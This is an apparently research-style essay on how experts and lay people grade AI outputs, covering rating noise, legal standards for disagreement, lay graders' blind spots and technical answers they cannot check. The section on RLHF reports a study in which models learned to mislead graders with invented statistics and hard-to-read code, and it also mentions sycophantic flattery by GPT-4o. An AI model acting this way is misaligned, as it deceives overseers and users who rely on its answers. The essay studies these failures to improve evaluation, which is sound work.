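The rating scale also affects how much experts seem to agree. *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial in which 15 clinicians graded medical AI outputs on four-point scales. On average, pairs of clinicians gave the same score between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time, depending on the type of output. Agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6% when the researchers merged the scores into broader categories. Some of this rise occurs because chance agreement is more likely with fewer options, but it also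 suggests that many disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

### Telling error from different norms

Two experts may score the same answer differently because one was tired or careless, or because they filled in missing facts differently. As B put it, "I might imagine a different person than you do." They may also agree on all the facts but disagree about what a good answer is. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) similarly distinguishes label noise, where a grader's label doesn't match their own judgement, from differences between graders' standards, where each grader applies their own standard consistently.

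The decomposition in Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, is a useful starting point. The book is about unwanted variation in judgements of the same case, such as two judges giving different sentences for the same crime. The authors call the total "system noise" and divide it in two:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise comes from some graders being harsher than others overall. Pattern noise comes from graders reacting differently to particular cases. Suppose that two graders score two answers:

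| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Grader's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader X | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Grader Y | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Answer's mean | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

X's mean is 1 point above the overall mean of 3.5 and Y's is 1 point below, so level noise² is 1. If leniency were the only difference, X would have given 4 and 5, and Y would have given 2 and 3. Each actual score is 1 point away from these values, so pattern noise² is also 1. System noise² is the sum of the two, so it should be 2. As a check, the scores for answer 1 are both 2 points from their mean, a squared distance of 4, and the scores for answer 2 both equal their mean, a squared distance of 0. The average of 4 and 0 is 2.

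Subtracting each grader's mean from their scores removes the level noise, but Y would still dislike answer 1 more than X does. Y may have a standard that answer 1 violates, or may have been tired when reading it. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book's ideas to cancer treatment, explains that pattern noise includes "occasion noise", caused by passing factors such as fatigue and time pressure.

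Repeat grading can separate the two explanations. If Y grades answer 1 again a month later, without remembering the first score, and gives it a 4, the original 1 was probably occasion noise. If Y gives it another 1, the cause is stable. Jafari and colleagues had each psychiatrist grade each answer only once, so they can't measure occasion noise. Occasion noise can hardly explain why C gave a 2 to 92% of answers on boundaries, but it could explain much of the disagreement on other factors.

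Researchers could test whether missing context explains graders' disagreement by telling every grader the user's age, history and access to care, then checking whether the scores converge. The closest existing evidence comes from Borgohain and Mariathas, who found that HealthBench's physicians split more often when context was missing. But they compared different conversations, and the ones without context may have been harder in other ways. A better test would be to grade the same conversation with and without the added context. For a chatbot, that context could be the user's earlier messages, since OpenAI notes that some risks only become clear over time.

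If graders give stable scores and have the same facts but still disagree, interviews can show whether they have different norms or just read the rubric differently. An interviewer can show C the rubric's description of a 4 and ask whether a referral without a reminder would meet it. If C says no because of the wording, the researchers should fix the wording. If C says an AI ought to remind people regardless of the rubric, the disagreement is about norms.

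Some disagreement between graders comes from the rating form. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes real differences of interpretation from both error and forced choice, where a grader must pick one of several options that seem acceptable. Two graders who both find a 3 and a 4 acceptable can pick different numbers without disagreeing. Letting graders mark every score they would accept would show that they agree.

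Neither these tests nor the noise formula shows whose norm is right. The formula counts C's strictness as level noise whether it is a quirk or a well-founded principle. Kahneman and colleagues define noise as *unwanted* variation, so before calling a difference in norms noise, someone has to decide that experts ought to give the same answer.

### How English law treats respectable disagreement

English courts have long had to deal with disagreement among doctors. John Bolam, a psychiatric patient, suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy that his doctor gave without a muscle relaxant. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), experts disagreed about whether relaxants were advisable. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors in the field accepts as proper, even if other doctors would act differently.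 The jury found for the hospital.

Two later cases limited this test. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that an expert opinion must also have a logical basis. A court can therefore reject the view of respectable doctors who have not sensibly weighed the risks and benefits, though judges rarely do. *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned a diabetic woman whose doctor had not warned her of a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The UK Supreme Court held that agreement among doctors does not settle what patients need to know. Doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, or that the doctor should know this particular patient would think significant.

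A developer could borrow this approach by asking graders whether a responsible body of psychiatrists would accept an answer, instead of whether they would have written it themselves. A and C might both say yes to an answer that refers the user to a doctor without mentioning that the user is talking to an AI. The developer could also follow *Bolitho* by requiring graders to give reasons that stand up to scrutiny, and *Montgomery* by giving users a say in what a chatbot should tell them about its limits.

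The Bolam test would work better for deciding whether to release a model than for training one. It sets a minimum standard, so it can't show which of two acceptable answers is better, and training requires that comparison. The test would also be easy to abuse, because a company that picks its own experts can usually find a few who approve of what its model does.

### When the whole profession is wrong

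If experts shared professional norms, a single expert would represent the others but would not necessarily be right, because people with the same training tend to share mistakes as well as standards. For decades, many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, until research linked this position to cot death. A panel of paediatricians in 1975 might have agreed almost perfectly that a chatbot was wrong to recommend putting babies to sleep on their backs.

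The psychiatrists' scores may contain a less obvious example. A and C argued about disclaimers, but both assumed that a good answer directs the user to appropriate help, and the rubric gives credit for this too. A user who can't afford a psychiatrist, or has had a bad experience with one, might have questioned that assumption, but psychiatrists' scores wouldn't reveal the objection, however closely they agreed.

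The same point follows from another formula that *Precision in the Face of Noise* takes from the book:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error. Suppose the profession scores a certain kind of answer 1 point too high on average, and noise² is 2, as in the example above. One grader then has a mean squared error of 1² + 2 = 3. If graders deviate from the profession's average independently, averaging four of them cuts the noise term to 2/4 and the mean squared error to 1.5. Averaging a thousand would still leave a mean squared error of about 1, because averaging does not reduce the bias they share.

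### Should developers average experts who disagree?

Averaging works well for random error. The average of the three psychiatrists' scores had an overall ICC of 0.525, about twice that of a single psychiatrist. If further psychiatrists were like these three, a standard formula implies that averaging nine psychiatrists' scores would bring the ICC above 0.75, the threshold for "excellent" on the scale Jafari and colleagues use. On boundaries, it would take 32. The psychiatrists would disagree as much as before, but another panel of the same size would produce similar averages, which is useful to a developer who wants to know what psychiatrists think on average.

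Jafari and colleagues object that the average may reflect a view that no expert holds. If expert A gives an answer a 4 on boundaries and expert C gives it a 2, the average is 3. Under the rubric, a 3 means that the answer has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive, which neither expert thought.

If experts' scores differ only because of honest mistakes, the average may still be the best estimate available, even if no expert gave that score. Averaging is a problem when a compromise is worse than what either expert wanted. Suppose one clinician wants a chatbot to give a suicidal user a crisis line and stop, while another wants it to keep talking so that the user doesn't feel dismissed. A model that begins a warm conversation and then breaks it off could be worse than either. Jafari and colleagues reasonably warn that training on averaged scores could produce this kind of incoherent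 behaviour, but they did not train a model to test this.

They recommend keeping the disagreement in the data instead. Experts would state their clinical approach before scoring, and the dataset would record it with each score. Developers would average scores only for factors on which experts agree well enough. If experts disagree sharply over a type of conversation, the system would act more cautiously or pass the conversation to a person. A service with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, could give more weight to experts whose approach suits that purpose.

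That would preserve information that averaging loses, but it would cost more. A developer would need several experts for each approach to distinguish the effect of the approach from the views of individual experts, and some experts won't fit neatly under any label. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that a general-purpose chatbot can't tell in advance whether the next user is in a crisis or casually looking for ways to cope, so it can't just pick the approach that fits.

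The developer has to reach a single decision, because the chatbot can send only one reply and the company must either release the model or hold it back. With a pass mark of 3 on boundaries, requiring every psychiatrist's approval would have passed at most 8% of the 360 answers, while requiring only one approval would have passed all of them. Keeping the scores separate makes the choice of rule visible but doesn't settle it. Developers should probably choose the rule before they see the scores, since afterwards it's tempting to choose one their model passes.

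## How lay people grade AI outputs

Most people who ask a chatbot about their diet, their homework or a quarrel with a friend have no training in the subject. Developers get these people's reactions when they collect thumbs-up clicks or votes on LMArena. Lay graders are cheaper than experts and much easier to find. They also look for different things in an output, which makes them poor graders of some qualities and the best available graders of others.

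### The criteria lay people write

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) extends work the team first released in 2024. It adds interviews with ten experts (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers) and ten lay people who had used a nutrition service or had help from a tutor or teaching assistant. Each person read three requests to a chatbot and wrote criteria for a good answer, then revised the criteria after reading answers from three language models. Five language models did the same task.

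For a request about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted products with less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre and protein. A lay person wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. For a woman with Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, a dietitian specified how much she should drink, and a lay person asked for a basic explanation of the disease. For a weight-loss request, a dietitian ruled out recommending ketogenic diets or intermittent fasting, while a lay person wanted examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar.

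The experts mostly drew on knowledge from outside the request and thought about long-term effects. The lay people cared more about whether they could use the answer now, and asked for plain language, affordable food, clear headings and steps they could follow. The models' criteria largely restated the request.

Experts also consider presentation. The dietitians in Szymanski and colleagues' study wanted the chatbot to ask about a person's eating history and state of mind, and the teachers wanted it to break problems into manageable steps. In *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026), experts assessed AI-written lifestyle advice in Dutch, and about half of their remarks addressed clarity. In twenty-two remarks, they objected that the advice was not written in basic Dutch. Some experts also found phrases such as "listen to your own body" too vague to act on.

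A lay grader could easily check the dietitian's sugar limit against a cereal packet, but would probably not have thought to set one. A dietitian who has known what Crohn's disease is for 20 years may forget that a new patient doesn't. Each group can supply criteria that the other would miss, and it is probably best to collect them before anyone sees an answer. Once they had read the models' answers, all the groups wrote more similar criteria, because they were reacting to the same text. Even then, experts tended to respond to errors and lay people to missing information.

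Twenty people are too few to show how common any of these criteria are. Nine of the ten lay people had a university degree, so they may have found the answers easier to follow than many users would. The study was about writing criteria, so it doesn't show how well lay people can tell whether an answer meets them.

### Crowdworkers and summaries

The best-known comparison of how experts and lay people apply criteria is *SummEval* (2020). Three experts and five crowdworkers scored each machine-written summary of an article from 1 to 5 on four qualities, which *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes as coherence, consistency with the facts in the article, fluency and relevance. The correlation between the two groups' scores was close to zero. Experts gave summaries with errors lower scores for coherence, consistency and relevance, but crowdworkers did not.

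The crowdworkers also gave each summary similar scores on all four qualities. They may have based all four scores on one general impression of the summary, which would explain why a factual error had no visible effect on the score for factual consistency.

Agreement would have been a bad guide to which group to trust. On a measure similar to kappa, the crowdworkers' agreement was 0.49, while the experts' was 0.41 in their first round of grading and 0.71 in their second. Later papers, such as *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025), cite the experts' agreement as a reason to hire experts. But *HaRiM+* (2022) points out that the experts received further instructions before the second round, and *SummEval* reports no second round for the crowdworkers. Some of the experts' higher agreement may therefore have come from the instructions.

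Researchers drew different lessons from this. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) used three Master's students with experience of summarisation instead of crowdworkers, citing *SummEval* as one reason. *UniSumEval* (2024) kept crowdworkers but accepted only those with a perfect score on a qualification test. It also included planted sentences that were always false, to catch inattentive workers. The annotations cost more than $30,000 for 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each, so careful lay grading is not especially cheap.

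### Do counselling replies need expert graders?

*SummEval* compared experts with anonymous crowdworkers, who may have been careless as well as untrained. *Are Experts Needed?* (Wu, Balloccu and colleagues, 2023) came closer to isolating the effect of expert training. The researchers recruited nine lay people they knew personally, paid them well and gave them a tutorial. The nine experts practised motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit such as smoking.

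Three lay people and three experts graded "reflections", short replies in which a counsellor conveys how they understand what the client has said. In one conversation, a young client complained that their mother had searched through their things. GPT-3 replied: "It sounds like you're really upset with her because she invaded your privacy." Other reflections came from the weaker GPT-2 or from real therapists. Without knowing the source, the graders decided whether each reflection made sense in the conversation and, if not, what was wrong with it.

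In a study by Wu and colleagues, the number of lay people who approved a GPT-2 reflection correlated strongly (0.74) with the number of experts who did. For GPT-3 reflections, the correlation was only 0.44. Wu and colleagues still conclude that lay people can be trusted to judge whether a reflection makes sense. But Reiter, who co-wrote the study, argues in *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?* (2023) that lay grading becomes less useful as models improve, perhaps because the remaining problems are subtler or because fluent text misleads lay people.

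Lay graders were stricter than experts on GPT-3's reflections, approving them 65% of the time compared with 82% for experts, so the study doesn't support the idea that fluency misled the lay graders. Much of the gap came from complaints of "parroting", meaning that the reflection repeated the client unnaturally. Lay graders used this label 19% of the time for GPT-3's reflections and experts 7%. Counsellors repeat a client's words on purpose, and someone who doesn't know this may mistake good practice for a fault. The correlation between lay and expert grades would probably also have fallen somewhat even if the lay graders had been just as skilled as before, because most of GPT-3's reflections were acceptable, which left fewer clear failures for both groups to spot.

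Wu and colleagues included the same 15 reflections by human therapists in both rounds. Lay graders approved these 84% of the time when the other reflections came from GPT-2, but only 60% when they came from GPT-3. The experts' approval fell from 82% to 73%, but this change was not statistically significant. One lay grader saw the same therapist's reflection in both rounds and called it coherent in the first and parroting in the second. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a lay grade depends partly on what else the grader has just read. Developers should therefore be cautious about comparing a new model's lay scores with those an older model received months earlier.

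### What lay people missed in emotional support

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied a quality that users might not notice. They took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

The researchers worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine behaviours, which fell into three groups. "Soothe" means comforting the user, "Reframe" means offering another way to see the situation, and "Endorse" means siding with the user's account of what happened and who is to blame. Suppose a woman writes that a colleague ignored her at lunch to humiliate her. "That must have hurt" soothes her, "she may have had something on her mind" reframes the event, and "she obviously did it on purpose" endorses the woman's account.

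According to two automated graders, GPT-5.6 was more comforting when instructed to act as a friend or a therapist than without instructions. It also endorsed more and reframed slightly less as a friend, but endorsed less and reframed more as a therapist.

Two graders from a university counselling programme, who counted as experts in the study, independently scored 60 of the responses. Ninety-four American adults used a simplified version of the experts' rubric to grade a pool of 90 responses that included those 60. Each adult read one post and graded its three responses, so about three lay people graded each response.

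| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two experts (weighted kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement between lay graders (ICC) | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Agreement of the lay average with the expert average (weighted kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Behaviours both experts saw that a lay majority also saw | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Behaviours neither expert saw that a lay majority also marked as absent | 59% | 80% | 86% |

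Individual lay graders barely agreed on any of the three, and on Endorse agreement was close to zero. The lay averages agreed better with the experts, since averaging cancels some individual error. The bottom two rows suggest that lay graders overreported comfort, often seeing it where both experts saw none, and underreported endorsement, missing 12 of the 30 cases that both experts had marked.

Lay graders rated the three versions of GPT-5.6 as about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was 2.73 for the version without instructions, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. They found the friend's answers slightly more desirable than the therapist's, at 2.93 and 2.67, but the differences in desirability between the three versions were not statistically significant. They correctly identified the role behind a response 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Chi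 and colleagues conclude that relying on users' preferences can miss harmful answers, because an answer can sound supportive while strengthening a harmful interpretation of events.

The evidence for this blind spot is only suggestive. Endorsement was hard for the experts too, who agreed with each other at 0.40, about as well as the lay average agreed with the expert average (0.41). Each lay average comes from only about three people, so it is unclear whether lay people in general overlook endorsement or whether three of them are too few to detect it reliably. There were only 30 endorsements to find, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Each expert also scored 60 responses and each lay person three, so the experts had more practice as well as more training.

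The similar helpfulness ratings are even harder to interpret. The friend and the therapist differed in endorsement by only about a third of a standard deviation, so lay graders could care about endorsement and still give the two roles similar average ratings. Both roles were also more comforting than the version without instructions, each by more than a third of a standard deviation, but lay graders didn't rate them as clearly more helpful. Overall helpfulness may be too crude a measure to detect differences of this size. A better test would be whether individual responses with more endorsement received higher ratings.

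### Ratings that follow expectations

Users also judge a model partly by what they have heard about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six GPT and Claude models. They first saw a web page that either described their model accurately or presented it as a more capable or a less capable one, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. Everyone then used their model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

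People who had read an inflated description of their model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before the tasks, compared with 4.79 for those who had read a modest one. Using the model narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The descriptions had no significant effect on the quality of the finished work. That depended on which model people had actually used.

Morabito and colleagues then looked at why people's impressions of the model had changed. The quality of the work barely predicted the change. People became more favourable towards the model if it had exceeded their expectations or if they felt more confident working with it.

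The paper's title is too strong for this evidence. Impressions start from a point partly set by expectations, so it isn't surprising that someone who expected GPT-3.5 and got GPT-5 was pleased. GPT-5 graded the finished work, and its scores correlated only weakly (0.30) with those of human graders, who agreed with one another no better. Noisy measurements of quality make any real link between quality and impressions look weaker than it is. The main experimental result doesn't depend on these scores, though. After the tasks, people who had read an inflated description of their model still rated it higher than people who had read a modest description rated theirs, even though the first group's models were weaker on average.

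The experiment had no expert graders, so it doesn't show that lay people are easier to influence than experts. A lawyer who has read glowing reviews of a model might be just as generous to it. Evaluations should therefore hide the model's name from all graders, as LMArena does until people have voted. This is harder when the grades come from ordinary use, because someone who clicks thumbs-up in ChatGPT knows which product they are using and has probably seen advertising for it.

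### Where lay people set the standard

Most of these comparisons used the experts' grades as the reference and marked lay graders down wherever they differed. For some questions, the lay graders' grades should be the reference instead.

An explanation is clear if its intended readers understand it, and experts can only predict whether they will. Experts who graded a maternal-health assistant barely agreed with one another when predicting this. But readers can think they understand dosage instructions when they don't, so asking them to explain the advice in their own words is a better test than asking them to rate its clarity.

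An answer's usefulness depends on the reader's circumstances, which the reader usually knows best. A dietitian can say whether a meal plan is healthy, but the person who has to follow it knows whether they can afford the food and have time to cook it. Similarly, a counselling client may find a reflection patronising because it repeats their words, even if counsellors consider it good practice. *VERVE* (2023), which presents a system for rewriting counsellors' non-reflective replies as reflections, had four graduate students without counselling experience grade the system's output from a client's point of view. This is sensible, though students imagining themselves as clients may not react as real clients would.

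Wheelchair users know better than a linguist whether a joke about wheelchair users offends them. But it is a value judgment whether a chatbot should avoid every joke that offends someone, and the case for lay graders there rests more on their authority to decide than on their knowledge.

Even if all oncologists agreed that blunt forecasts leave patients better prepared but more anxious, more medical evidence could not settle whether the preparation is worth the anxiety. Patients have a better claim to decide that than oncologists do, because they live with the result. The *Montgomery* ruling on medical risks rests on similar reasoning.

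Moral philosophers can improve a lay panel's reasoning about ethics without replacing its vote. They are trained to spot inconsistencies and to think of cases that others overlook, and lay graders can assess the arguments they make. One objection is that this training makes philosophers experts in ethics, who should grade instead of lay people, but philosophers disagree with one another about fundamental questions.

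A stronger objection is that lay people may base their answer to a value question on a factual mistake. Someone might prefer gentle forecasts because they wrongly believe that bad news shortens patients' lives. This is a good reason to tell graders the relevant facts first, but it doesn't justify letting the experts who supply those facts make the decision. Experts can still influence the outcome a great deal by choosing which facts to include.

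Lay people have authority only over the parts of an output that raise questions of value. For example, patients' views on the tone of an answer are not evidence that a drug dose in it is safe.

### Which lay people?

If lay graders have authority because they represent the people affected, it matters who they are. Developers often recruit whoever is convenient. *UniSumEval* accepted crowdworkers only from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Morabito and colleagues recruited Americans who had completed more than 100 earlier studies and had almost never had their work rejected. These are reasonable ways to get careful work in English, but graders chosen this way don't represent the public of any country.

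DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, contains safety ratings of 1,340 conversations between people and a chatbot. Far more people rated each conversation than the usual three or five, and the dataset records details such as the graders' gender, age group and ethnicity. Because it keeps all the individual ratings, researchers can compare how different groups answered. Homan and colleagues did so and found that graders' views of what was safe varied with combinations of these characteristics, particularly ethnicity and gender.

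Such differences can change a verdict. Suppose 30% of one group and 60% of another consider a conversation unsafe. If the first group makes up 80% of a large panel that decides by majority, 36% of the panel (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60%) will vote "unsafe" and the conversation will pass. If the proportions are reversed, 54% will vote "unsafe" and it will fail, even though nobody has changed their mind or made a mistake.

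Hiring more people in the same proportions would make the 36% more precise without making it more representative. A panel that matches the population can also be unfair to a minority. If a joke offends nearly all wheelchair users and hardly anyone else, a representative panel will approve it by a large majority. The developer has to decide whether to count everyone equally or give more weight to the people the joke is about. If the dataset records who gave each rating, others can at least see how that choice changes the results.

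However, demographic groups only roughly predict people's views. Members of the same group often disagree, so a developer who hires two people from each group can't assume that they represent the rest.

### When users prefer what is bad for them

The most serious objection to relying on lay graders is that people's preferences can conflict with their interests. OpenAI's users seemed to like the version of GPT-4o that flattered them and endorsed their impulsive plans. A person who is angry with a friend may prefer a chatbot that says the friend is to blame, even if this prolongs the quarrel. Training on such preferences will teach models to please people rather than help them. On this view, developers should listen to experts about what is good for users.

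Quick ratings are weak evidence of what users want, because a thumbs-up records how an answer felt before the user has found out what comes of following it. Developers can collect better evidence. If a user asked for advice about a quarrel, for example, they could ask for another rating a month later, when the user knows how it turned out. They could also describe the likely effects of an AI constantly agreeing with its users and ask people whether they would want that.

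Asking more specific questions only partly solves the problem. Chi and colleagues asked lay graders directly about endorsement, but they still missed 40% of the cases on which both experts agreed. The researchers therefore recommend combining users' ratings, which show how people experience a model, with separate checks for behaviours that users tend to overlook. Clinically trained people or automated graders would carry out these checks, which show how often a model sides with its users.

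Neither of them shows how often a model *should* side with its users. Chi and colleagues did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and they point out that it can be appropriate when someone really has been treated unfairly. An expert who assumes that less endorsement is always better could misjudge users' interests as badly as the users do. Long-term studies of what happens to people would help more here than either kind of grader.

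Some users will know the risks and still want a chatbot that always agrees with them. If they are adults and only they are affected, a developer has a good reason to respect that choice, as it might respect a preference for blunt answers. The reason is weaker when a user is in crisis and may not be able to weigh the risks, or when the answer affects other people. For example, a colleague whom a user discusses with the chatbot has an interest in whether it calls her malicious, but she can't rate the conversation.

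## Technical content that lay graders cannot check

Lay people are often the best graders of whether an answer is clear or useful, but they may be unable to tell whether a technical answer is correct. They still have to grade it, so they rely on signs that usually go with correct answers, such as fluent writing, confidence, detail and citations. Training on these grades rewards a language model for producing those signs, whether or not the content is right.

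### A wrong answer that looks right

Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot how to sort a list of prices from lowest to highest in JavaScript, the programming language that most websites use. The chatbot tells her to write prices.sort(), says this puts the list in ascending order, and gives an example in which 5, 3, 8 becomes 3, 5, 8. It also links to the documentation.

The answer is wrong because, by default, this function treats numbers as text and compares them one character at a time. It would sort prices of 5, 30 and 8 as 30, 5, 8, just as a dictionary puts "banana" before "cat" although "banana" is longer.

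Here, a lay grader can check that the answer addresses the question, is easy to follow, and links to a real page that describes the default order as ascending. She can also run the example and see that it works. The linked page explains that the function converts numbers to text, but she may not see why this matters. A programmer would probably remember how the function treats numbers, or would at least try it on numbers of different lengths. That test takes no more skill than running the example, but a grader without training has no reason to think of it.

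### How training rewards convincing mistakes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes mistakes like this more convincing. It compared two small language models before and after RLHF, one that answered questions about a long text and one that solved programming problems.

For the reading questions, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five graders, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could see the text and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming problems, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. The graders did not know which version of the model they were grading.

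The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using one reward model trained on earlier graders' verdicts on similar arguments and another trained on users' votes on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the graders, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

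| | Reading, trained on graders' verdicts | Reading, trained on Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in graders' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Graders' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that graders approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made the models' answers hardly any more accurate, but graders approved them more often. After one kind of training, graders misjudged answers to the reading questions more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The programming graders spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the higher approval rate.

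One reading question was about funding for free-to-read, open-access journals. Before training, the model gave a loose argument for the wrong answer, based on publishers' costs. After training, it supported the same answer with invented statistics, which a grader cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so graders stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the graders wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its tidier layout made the mistake easy to find.

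The programming result needs careful interpretation because the model's reward came from simple tests rather than from people, so it isn't surprising that the model learned to pass them. But the reward matched graders' verdicts almost as closely as graders matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), so it was a fair imitation of how they graded. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled graders far less often. This suggests that the problem comes from grades that miss errors, not from this kind of training in general.

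Both models were tiny by today's standards. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to spot, and the experiment can't show which effect is larger. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o is a later and much bigger case, though its users rewarded flattery rather than false technical claims.

### More time and a search engine

The texts in the reading experiment averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most people would need a quarter of an hour to read. The graders had three minutes, so their mistakes don't show that they were incapable of judging the answers. Because the reference answers came from three to five people who had read the same texts without a time limit, more time would probably have helped the graders a great deal on this task.

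Extra time helps much less when a grader lacks the necessary knowledge. GPQA, a benchmark by Rein and colleagues (2024), has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the field chose the right answer 34% of the time, although they spent more than 30 minutes on average and could use the web freely. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. People who held or were studying for a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes discovered later.

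The 34% comes from questions that specialists tried to make impossible to answer by searching, so it doesn't mean that lay people get two in three technical questions wrong. A lay grader can look up plenty of technical facts. The selection is stronger in GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions, which are the ones developers usually report. It includes only questions that both expert checkers got right and most of the non-experts got wrong, so using it to compare experts with lay people would guarantee that the experts did better.

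GPQA also tested whether people could answer questions, which is not quite the same as grading someone else's answer. An AI's explanation gives graders something to check, but it can also mislead them, as the invented statistics did. Pooling many lay graders may not help if they all make the same plausible mistake.

Experts can misgrade answers too. At 65% accuracy, an expert who graded a perfect model against her own answers would mark about a third of its answers as wrong. This situation is no longer far-fetched, because models have improved substantially since the benchmark came out, when GPT-4 scored 39%.

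### Reference answers and smaller steps

With a reference answer, a lay grader can compare two answers instead of judging the technical content herself. If the shop owner's grader had a correct solution, she could see that it included an extra instruction telling the function to compare prices as numbers, and that the chatbot's version didn't. This works well for short answers that can only be right in one way. With longer answers, a lay grader may not be able to tell whether a difference from the reference is an error or another good solution. Someone also has to write a correct reference.

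Graders can divide an answer into steps and check each one. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that people can follow arguments they could not have come up with. They can check whether the argument is consistent and whether the facts it rests on are true. The hope behind having AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a lay grader is that the grader can judge their arguments in this way.

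One step in the JavaScript answer is the unstated assumption that the function treats prices as numbers. A lay grader could test this in a minute if it were written down, but someone would first have to notice the assumption. Splitting an answer into steps helps only if the faulty step is listed. Wen and colleagues mention several ways for AI to help graders, including breaking up the task, writing tests and criticising the answer, but they note that most studies had not tried these methods on subtle, misleading errors.

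Dividing the work also lets different people check different parts. Irving and Askell give the example of deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. They add that some questions need more specialisms than any one person has. A developer could ask a surgeon whether the operation was normal practice and a lawyer what the law requires. But the verdict depends on how the two answers fit together. The surgeon may use "normal practice" to mean something other than the standard in the lawyer's test, and neither expert is likely to notice the mismatch alone.

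Irving and Askell also expect that sufficiently advanced AI could raise questions that need deeper expertise than any human has. Mathematics is now a good place to look for such questions, because its problems are hard and most have a definite answer.

### When the experts' answers are wrong

FrontierMath is a benchmark of mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* by Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark. Epoch AI promised a thorough human review. The corrected version followed on 12 June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

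According to systems-analysis.ru, 135 of the 350 problems were corrected and 12 were removed, or 42% in total. Some corrections changed the wording of a problem, so this is not the share of reference answers that were false. On the same figures, errors affected 19 of the 50 research-level problems (38%) and 128 of the other 300 (43%), so they were not confined to the hardest problems.

These were short-answer problems with a fixed answer key, which should be about the easiest kind of expert work to grade. Even so, the specialists who vetted the problems missed many errors that only came to light in a review with AI help. That help is useful, but it means the people setting the standard partly relied on the kind of system the benchmark measures.

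### What a proof checker settles

In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Many came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) that 127 of the solved problems had such code. Infobae reported in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) that about 42% of the main results had it by late November.

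OpenAI warned that some of the other results could contain errors, and within a day it withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), reports that none of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof.

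A wrong sign is easy to miss in papers that often run past 100 pages. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* summarises a June declaration in which an international group of mathematicians warned that a proof can look convincing and still contain an almost invisible error. Experts who read quickly can make the same mistake as the shop owner's grader.

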